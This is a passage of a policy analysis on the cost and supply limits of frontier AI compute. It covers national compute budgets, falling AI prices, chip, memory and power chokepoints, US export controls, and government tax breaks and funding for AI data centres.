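Few people expected companies to spend this much. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations might be possible by 2030 and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. He proposed that the United States and its allies carry out such runs together in a public-private partnership. Companies have since found the money themselves, though nobody has announced a run of that size.

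An Apollo-era share of today's GDP, $259 billion a year, would add about a third to what the four companies spend, but it would probably increase the supply of chips by less. Demand already exceeds supply, so much of the money would go to outbidding the same companies for chips, which would raise the price for everyone. Berg and Ho say they left such price effects out.

Pooling chips that already exist avoids this problem. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute without any new construction. Epoch AI's later figures may explain why. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and most of the rest belonged to no single effort. A US national project would therefore have to mostly redirect private compute rather than add to it. The chips it took would already have users, and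 the government would have to compensate the chips' owners or legally compel them to hand over the compute.

Outspending the companies without using their chips would cost the government far more. Fitzgerald expects the four companies' capital spending to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, or about 3% of GDP. The United States spends roughly the same share on defence, so the government would need something like a second defence budget to match them.

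### A country with a GDP of $4 trillion

Japan, Britain and India each have a GDP a little above $4 trillion. The table shows what frontier compute would cost a country of that size, based on Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site.

| Purchase | Cost | Share of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt, construction and equipment | $38 billion | 1% |
| One gigawatt, yearly cost with capital spread over its life | $8.5 billion a year | 0.2% |
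| Five to six gigawatts, construction and equipment | $190–228 billion | 5–6% |
| Replacing the servers of five to six gigawatts over six years | $20–24 billion a year | 0.5–0.6% |
| Replacing them over three years | $40–48 billion a year | 1–1.2% |
| Expanding from there to 12 gigawatts | $228–266 billion | 6–7% |

The country could afford the first gigawatt. At OpenAI's ratio, the site would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in under three weeks. Governments of rich countries typically spend between 0.5% and 1% of GDP on research, which here means $20 billion to $40 billion a year. The site would cost $8.5 billion a year, between a fifth and two-fifths of that amount. This would be only about 6% of the defence budget if the country spent 3.5% of GDP on defence, the level NATO members have agreed to reach by 2035. For comparison, Britain's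 planned national AI supercomputer has a budget of £750 million, or about $1 billion.

Keeping pace costs much more. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Building that much in one year would cost more than the country's defence budget, even at NATO's new target. Spread over the equipment's life, the cost would be $43 billion to $51 billion a year. Anthropic, a leading developer, spends nearly that much on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates its spending at close to $40 billion a year, about 1% of such a country's GDP.

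The country would also have to keep replacing its hardware. The factors that Epoch AI uses to spread capital costs over time imply that about $24 billion of each $38 billion goes to servers and networking, and replacing these over six years would cost about as much as a modest national research budget. The new chips would be faster, so the country's compute would still grow, but the leaders' compute is growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027. If it reached 12, the country would have to spend well over $200 billion again to keep up, only a year after the first purchase.

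A government that trains a model only for its own use would need much less hardware than OpenAI, because much of OpenAI's compute serves paying customers around the world. But those customers also help pay for OpenAI's chips, while the government would have to pay for its experiments and training out of taxes.

These prices also exclude research staff, who account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They add that money alone does not buy the know-how of the leading laboratories.

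Several countries could share the cost. Japan, Britain and Germany have a combined GDP of about $14 trillion, so five to six gigawatts of compute would cost them about 1.5% of one year's output. They would have to agree on where to build, whose companies to hire and who gets to use the machines.

### Whether waiting is cheap

A government might avoid most of this spending by waiting. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of the questions in a PhD-level science exam correctly, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

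The price of a new level of performance drops by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because developers charge a premium until competitors catch up. Waiting a few months therefore saves most of the money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and finds that progress at the frontier has relied on models that cost more to run. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Someone who uses AI for a long task also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results.

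The cost of training a model to a given standard falls more slowly than these prices for using one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If chips also become 30% more cost-effective each year, the cost of training to a fixed standard falls by a factor of about 3.7 annually. A run that costs $800 million today would cost about $220 million in a year and $60 million in two. Woodward and Rogoyski also quote Epoch AI figures showing that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has risen 3.5-fold a year since 2020, about as fast as the cost of reaching a fixed standard would fall.

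A government may not need to train its own models. The best open-weight models that run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Almost any government can afford to run capable open-weight or licensed models for its sensitive work on machines it controls, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars.

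Last year's model is good enough when the task has a fixed standard. Translating a tax form or summarising a medical record does not get harder because someone else has a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of cyber defence is also like this, including sorting through security logs and reviewing code.

A model that trails the frontier is not good enough when the standard depends on what a rival can do. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test asked models to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, software that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target program runs, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten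 attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance. An intelligence agency might get it, and a country that had only Kimi K3 would be at a disadvantage against such an agency. A company with only Kimi K3 would also be at a disadvantage if it sold software in competition with firms that use the newest models, as would a safety institute that wants to study models' behaviour before the public encounters it. In these cases a government would need access to frontier models, which it could rent from a developer for much less than the price of a cluster. However, the developer or the developer's government could cut off that access.

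Waiting also works only if others keep paying to develop frontier models and either publish them or let the methods spread. China could stop its companies from releasing model weights, and the United States has considered restricting the use of Chinese models. A government can reduce this risk by keeping copies of good models and the machines to run them, but the copies would fall further behind the frontier each year.

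### Whether the money would last

The historical programmes show that a democracy can raise spending on a technology very quickly. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times its original estimate, and in 1944 congressional leaders gave it nearly unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it.

The funding fell almost as quickly as it had risen. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing. The Congressional Research Service recounts a similar rise and fall in federal spending on energy technology. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel projects that industry considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, after oil prices had fallen and it had lost the Reagan administration's support.

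The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and the government itself was the customer. The energy programmes had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and their success depended on whether private buyers wanted the result. A frontier AI project would share the sense of a foreign threat with the first two, but in other ways it looks more like the energy programmes. It has no agreed end point like the moon landing, and its models would compete with cheap commercial ones, as synthetic fuel had to compete with cheap oil. A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI would give a finance minister a strong argument for cancelling the project.

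US funding for nuclear weapons, by contrast, has lasted. When the Manhattan Project ended in 1946, a permanent civilian agency took over its work, and the United States still pays for weapons laboratories because rival countries still have nuclear arsenals. Public frontier AI would probably need a similar reason, such as a visible lead by China, to survive several changes of government.

Budget procedures also make it harder for a government to pay for frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Budget Authority by Subfunction* (2017) compares an American agency's budget authority to money in a checking account. The agency can sign contracts against it, but the Treasury may take several years to pay out the money for a large project. Meanwhile, Congress can take back what remains, as it did with most of the money for President Carter's synthetic fuels programme.

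The record for computing capacity at a single site is doubling every seven months, so a government cluster planned to match it would have less than a third of the leader's capacity if approval took a year. Congress has already refused the $1.2 billion that the White House requested for the Genesis Mission's supercomputers, a tiny sum by the industry's standards.

Companies can commit themselves for longer than governments can. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. Few legislatures would commit their successors to spending that much, though some approve warships and other weapons years in advance.

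Private money may not last either. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. If investors lost patience, a government with steady funding could catch up without raising its budget, because the companies would slow down and chips would become cheaper. But voters might well lose interest in AI at the same time.

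### Paying for it with income from AI

A public project could recover some of its costs by renting out machines. A one-gigawatt site with 900,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $11 billion a year if customers paid $2 per chip-hour and used 70% of the hours. The site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or less if the government borrows more cheaply than a company can. To break even, the government would need to rent out about three-quarters of the site, leaving about a quarter for public purposes.

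This works only while rents stay high. If they fell by a quarter, even renting out the whole site would not cover the cost. Rents ought to fall once supply catches up with demand. The government would then be left with a large cloud business while its private competitors were cutting prices.

Taxes on AI companies would raise less than the size of the industry suggests. The $62 billion of free cash flow would pay for fewer than two gigawatts even if the US government took all of it. Reported profits are higher because they deduct only the year's depreciation, but the companies have already spent much of the cash on data centres. Most other countries have no leading AI company to tax.

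The largest possible source of money is economic growth. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if total AI capex more than doubled annually. Capex might be $1 trillion in 2027, and it could keep growing that fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. That growth would also raise tax revenue. If AI made a $4 trillion economy 1% larger, a government that takes 40% of GDP in taxes would receive an extra $16 billion a year, enough to cover the yearly cost of nearly two gigawatts of compute.

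The government would collect the tax years after paying for the chips, so it would have to borrow against growth that might not come. The tax would come from businesses that use AI, whoever owns the data centres. A country whose businesses used foreign models productively would therefore collect much the same revenue without building a frontier cluster, as long as its suppliers kept selling to it.

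## Chips and electricity as limits on states and firms

A government with enough money still needs companies to sell it chips and a utility to supply electricity, and some of these suppliers can refuse. A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain where very few suppliers exist, buyers would need years to replace them, and an owner or a government can refuse to serve a particular customer. An input can be scarce without being a chokepoint. Copper, for example, may be expensive, but many countries mine it, so no single mine or government can cut a buyer off.

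### From chip design to memory

A customer that Nvidia turned away could buy GPUs from AMD or rent Google's or Amazon's own chips. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. But all four companies are American, so the US government can stop all of them from supplying a customer. Chip design therefore gives Washington much more power to deny customers compute than it gives Nvidia.

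TSMC manufactures nearly all of these designs. It had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include simple chips, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Samsung is still trying to get more working chips out of its 2-nanometre process, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects TSMC's plants to be at full capacity by the end of 2026, so further growth will have to come mainly from new capacity. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites people in the supply chain who say TSMC now asserts its bargaining power more openly.

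TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

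ASML fits the definition of a chokepoint more clearly than any other company in the chain, because no other company sells an EUV machine. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that people had been discussing a Chinese competitor for 25 years and that China still had a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, 2026), though he has an interest in saying so. Export rules already bar ASML's most advanced machines from China (IO+, *ASML raises revenue forecast amid sustained AI demand*, 2026).

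AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make almost all of it. The market research firm Counterpoint Research projected that SK Hynix would supply 54% of the newest generation in 2026, Samsung 28% and Micron 18%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so the two countries' governments could together cut off almost any buyer.

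The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that memory makers need at least four to five years to add more silicon wafers, the discs from which they cut chips, and that the industry's wafer supply is more than 20% below demand (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). SK Hynix is building an HBM plant in Indiana, but it will not begin volume production until the third quarter of 2029 (The Korea Times, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). A customer refused by one memory maker could try the other two, but they currently have little to spare.

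### Bidding for a fixed supply

Memory prices rose steeply in 2026 as rich buyers competed for a supply that can hardly grow. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer, and makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. In February, Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported a forecast that server DRAM prices would rise by about 90% from the previous quarter, a record. DRAM contract prices then rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, according to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026).

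One common memory chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). In the third quarter, DRAM makers' revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, but the amount of memory they shipped rose by only about 4%. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%.

A government that bid for this memory would mostly raise the price further, and if it outbid a domestic AI company, the country would have no more compute than before. A late buyer would also find much of the supply already committed. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The agreements are with 14 large customers, and SK Hynix's HBM customers want twice as much as it can deliver, according to *Cererea pentru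 cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (Mediafax, 2026).

High prices eventually increase supply. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025. Designers can also use less memory per chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of eight memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50% more GPUs. A government could sign a long contract that helps pay for a new factory, but it might not get the chips until near the end of the decade.

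Some governments can use the law to secure chip-making capacity that money can't buy quickly. Under an American rule of January 2026, a company that wants to sell certain AI chips to China must certify that making them will not divert factory capacity from American customers, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The rule favours American buyers at TSMC's factories in Taiwan and costs the US government nothing. Britain or India could not do the same, because neither has a company like Nvidia to regulate.

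### The price of a year's delay

A grid connection is a chokepoint only locally. The local network is usually the only supplier, replacing it takes years, and the utility or its regulator can refuse to connect a developer. But the developer can build in another state or country, and no foreign government can withhold a domestic connection.

For now, waiting is a bigger problem than refusal. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

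Many developers therefore generate their own electricity. xAI's Colossus, for example, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. On-site power can let a data centre open a year or more sooner, but it costs more in most places and is hard to scale to several gigawatts. Large turbines now take two to three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, is sold out through 2028.

To estimate the cost of waiting, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They assume that a hyperscaler builds it on an empty site, fills it with Nvidia GB200 servers and pays from its own cash. They count 12 years of income and costs, plus the site's value at the end, and average the case where the site waits for the grid with the case where it starts on its own power. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table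 shows how much value it would lose from various changes.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive mainly because it postpones revenue. In the model, the site earns nearly $200 million a month when it begins running at full capacity. If the price of renting chips fell, a delay would cost less and the price of electricity would matter more. Losses rise unevenly, by $353 million in the first six months of delay, $190 million in the next six and $334 million in the six after that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any one figure.

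Even if the true cost were half as large, a fast permit would be valuable for a government to offer. If the loss grows in proportion to size, saving a year on a one-gigawatt site is worth about $5.4 billion to its owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest faster reviews for developers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A government could also ask for a share of the computing time to get public compute without buying chips.

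The offer works only if officials can shorten the wait. A permit does not help a project that still lacks a transformer, and moving one project up the queue may delay a factory or a housing estate. Developers can also compare countries, which limits how much any one government can demand.

### Where developers can build quickly

The United Arab Emirates builds large data centres fastest of the ten countries in the Carnegie study, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These rough medians leave out early planning and land permits. Individual projects can be much faster, as when OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site in 13 months.

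American developers owe much of their speed to on-site gas and to states such as Texas that make building easy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, but the recent war between the United States and Iran has disrupted Emirati ports and raised insurance costs. If the conflict added a year to construction and raised other costs, a site in the UAE would be worth about 8% less than an American one.

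Congested grids are a large part of the problem in Europe. Some British electricity providers have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid, and some data-centre developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium. France has tried to shorten the wait by preparing sites in advance. Construction of the EU's gigafactories had not begun by June 2026, more than a year after the EU announced them.

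The model does not cover China, where electricity is plentiful. China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Its government can override local opposition and speed up permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. China is therefore limited more by chips than by electricity. American companies can get chips but have to wait for power. The Gulf states have energy and money but need American permission to import the best chips.

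### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain more than any other government. It requires licences to export advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment and extended its rules to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024).

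The US Commerce Department does not allow sales of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, to China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed licence applications for the older H200 and similar chips case by case. Before that, its default was to deny them. Chinese buyers may receive at most half as many of these chips as American customers and may not use them for military purposes, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. The US government takes 25% of the price.

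Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The department tried to stop this with a rule it released on November 16, 2026. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

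The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because officials think chips are especially likely to leak from them, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Officials will approve applications from the UAE by default, and some Emirati buyers need no licence. The department has yet to explain how it will judge applications from data centres.

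Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a location tracker or another way for the government to check where they are.
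- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. If negotiations failed to produce matching rules, the United States would impose its own on foreign companies.

### What the controls have achieved

Licences are a poor measure of how many chips reach China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approved chips would roughly fill a one-gigawatt site. But in July an official told Congress that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approved orders for Alibaba, Tencent and others that are marked "not shipped" in the official records.

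US and Chinese restrictions both kept H200 deliveries low. Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The companies wanted the chips and had ordered more than 2 million.

China makes few AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made 1% to 4% as many as the United States and its suppliers in 2025 and will make only 1% to 2% as many in 2026. This percentage could fall without Chinese output falling, because American companies were buying many more chips each year. *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives a similar, older estimate that SMIC was expected to make about 200,000 AI processors for Huawei in 2025,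 while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million. SMIC's lack of EUV machines probably explains much of the gap, so the controls on tools seem to have had a large effect.

Smugglers have reduced the effect of the controls on finished chips. Typically, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some shipments have contained 10,000 GPUs. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China secretly in three months. At $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 25,000 to 40,000 chips. That is enough for a serious training cluster but far fewer than Chinese companies tried to buy openly.

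Location checks could make smuggling harder. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between them. A chip that should be in Malaysia but replies too slowly to a nearby server may have moved. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

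### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of the controls argue that when a government uses a chokepoint to restrict chip sales, it weakens that chokepoint. When Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei has less competition there and more money to improve its chips. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own designs since the first American bans in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is good enough for many customers, though slower than Nvidia's best. The Trump administration used this argument to justify allowing H200 sales to China.

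The argument is plausible, but China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the bans. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to the Carnegie study. It also kept discouraging purchases of H200s after the United States allowed their sale, which suggests that access to American chips would not have persuaded it to stop trying to replace them. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but manufacturers still have to produce enough of them.

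Chinese substitutes have grown fastest in memory. CXMT nearly doubled its share of the DRAM market in the year to mid-2026, and a planned factory would bring its output close to Samsung's, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). By the third quarter its share was 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But CXMT has grown by selling ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, so its growth is weak evidence about the effect of export controls. It has yet to show that it can make the newest HBM in large volumes.

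Banning chip exports to China increases demand for Chinese chips, while banning exports of chipmaking tools makes those chips harder to produce. A government that bans the chips but allows the tools gives Chinese manufacturers both a protected market and the means to supply it. The United States and its allies still do this to some extent. China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, though it did not buy the company's most advanced machines. The Match Act would restrict more of these sales, and Chinese chipmakers would then depend more on domestic toolmakers, who by Fouquet's account are still far behind.

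## What AI companies already draw from the state

American limits on chip sales to China are also a form of state support, because they leave more chips for American companies. Private investors pay for most of the hardware behind frontier AI, and some writers treat the whole build-out as a private achievement. Palladium, a magazine of political essays, takes this view of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025. Unlike the Apollo programme, Stargate did not have the federal government as its underwriter or customer.

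Private companies buy most of the chips for frontier AI, but they also draw on state money and tax breaks. One of the four original investors in Stargate, a US data-centre project, was MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi. Texas, where the first Stargate site stands, exempts large data centres from sales tax.

### Research, permits and loans

Governments funded AI research long before the current boom. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme that funded work on machine vision, self-driving vehicles and parallel computers. Its influence on today's language models is hard to trace. Public grants also paid to train many of the researchers AI companies later hired, and funded many ideas that failed.

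A permit costs a government very little and can be worth more to a developer than a subsidy. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs an American site more than losing its state tax incentives. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the White House science office for faster environmental reviews of data centres on federal land, and for no review where construction would do little harm.

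Federal loans can help data centres indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years.

### Tax relief for data centres

Most American states charge no sales tax on data-centre equipment. They passed these exemptions when data centres were much smaller, and the cost has since grown far beyond what legislators expected. The figures below come from Bloomberg; *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (Cobler, 2026); *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026); and findings by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, which AutoInformed reprinted.

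| State | Tax forgone in a recent year | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (projection for fiscal 2026) | $10 million in 2020 |
| Virginia | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) | About $100 million a year in first projections |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion (2025) | $555 million in 2024 |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion (fiscal 2026) | $5–30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 |
| Indiana, Amazon only | $561 million (2025) | $50.5 million in 2024 |

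Georgia, Virginia, Ohio and Texas together give up about $7 billion a year. That is a lot for a state budget, but only about 1% of the four largest hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026.

Virginia's legislature found that the exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The extra business it attracted paid $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar forgone, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The 22 cents excludes the property taxes that data centres pay to cities and counties, which can be large. Each $1 million of relief also supported 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. Virginia therefore forgoes about $34,000 in tax for each job.

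These estimates depend heavily on how many data centres companies would have built anyway. University of Georgia researchers estimate that about 70% of those in their state would have been, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (2026). Indiana officials argue that much of the investment there would have gone elsewhere without the tax break. Both may be right, because an exemption can move a site from Ohio to Indiana without adding to the national total. In that case, the states are mostly competing with one another for the same data centres.

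National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. That is a fair objection to the word "subsidy", but states still forgo the revenue. Indiana has promised Amazon's New Carlisle campus its exemption for 50 years.

Federal tax relief looks much larger. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full price of new equipment in the year they buy it, under a rule known as bonus depreciation. Congress did not design the rule for AI, but it has helped cut corporate tax payments even as profits rise, according to *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026). ITEP, a tax research group, counts a combined $68 billion in federal tax breaks for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2025, including breaks unrelated to AI.

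The total also overstates the benefit, because bonus depreciation mostly postpones tax. A company that deducts a server's whole price this year has nothing left to deduct for it next year. In the Carnegie model, ending bonus depreciation would cost a 100-megawatt site $61 million over its life, less than a fifth of what state incentives are worth to it.

A research credit, by contrast, permanently reduces a company's tax. Meta claims the credit on its data centres by classifying them as experimental pilot models, which saved it $2 billion in 2024 and almost $4 billion in 2025, according to *Meta’s AI data centers* (The News International). Senators have asked Meta to justify the claim, and the company replies that the buildings require real experimentation (Gioino, 2026, *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%*).

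Some of this relief may not last. The senator who will chair the tax-writing committee from January 2027 wants to end bonus depreciation for data centres and tax their revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Another senator has proposed taxing that revenue at 10%. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site that earns $11 billion a year would owe $1.1 billion, more than its yearly running costs.

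### Government customers, trade deals and foreign state funds

Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts help the companies as a sign of trust, but they are small. OpenAI's revenue is running at nearly $70 billion a year, according to The News International, so the full $200 million would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue.

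Trade diplomacy can involve larger sums. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, of which OpenAI intends to use one gigawatt. At American prices the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. OpenAI could not have arranged this alone, because the chips need American export licences.

The Gulf states also invest directly. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 as part of a $20 billion round, and investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round, according to Nairametrics. In October 2025 a group including MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. These investments are not subsidies, because state funds expect a profit, but the funds can often wait longer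 for it than private investors can. Their governments may also want chips and data centres at home.

The state has therefore contributed to frontier AI, but taxpayers have paid for only a small part of the hardware. American companies depend on the state less for money than for permission to build, connect to the grid and export chips.

### China's version

The Chinese state plays a more direct role. According to Palladium, it plans to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national grid of AI data centres, and it wants Chinese factories to make 80% of the country's AI chips by 2028. In 2024 it had already added up to $47.5 billion to its earlier support for the chip industry, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The data-centre plan averages $59 billion a year, about 8% of what the four American hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent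 also spend their own money.

In a typical Chinese data-centre project, a provincial government allocates the land and a state bank lends the money. The bank gives more weight to national priorities than to the site's expected income. State-owned telephone carriers build many of the data centres. The largest carrier, China Mobile, planned to spend about 37 billion yuan ($5 billion) on computing in 2025.

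Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered data centres towards western China, where electricity costs 40% less than in the east. But a 40% discount on the American electricity price would save a one-gigawatt site only about $240 million a year, under 3% of its total cost for the year. Chinese chips also do less computing per watt, which offsets part of the saving.

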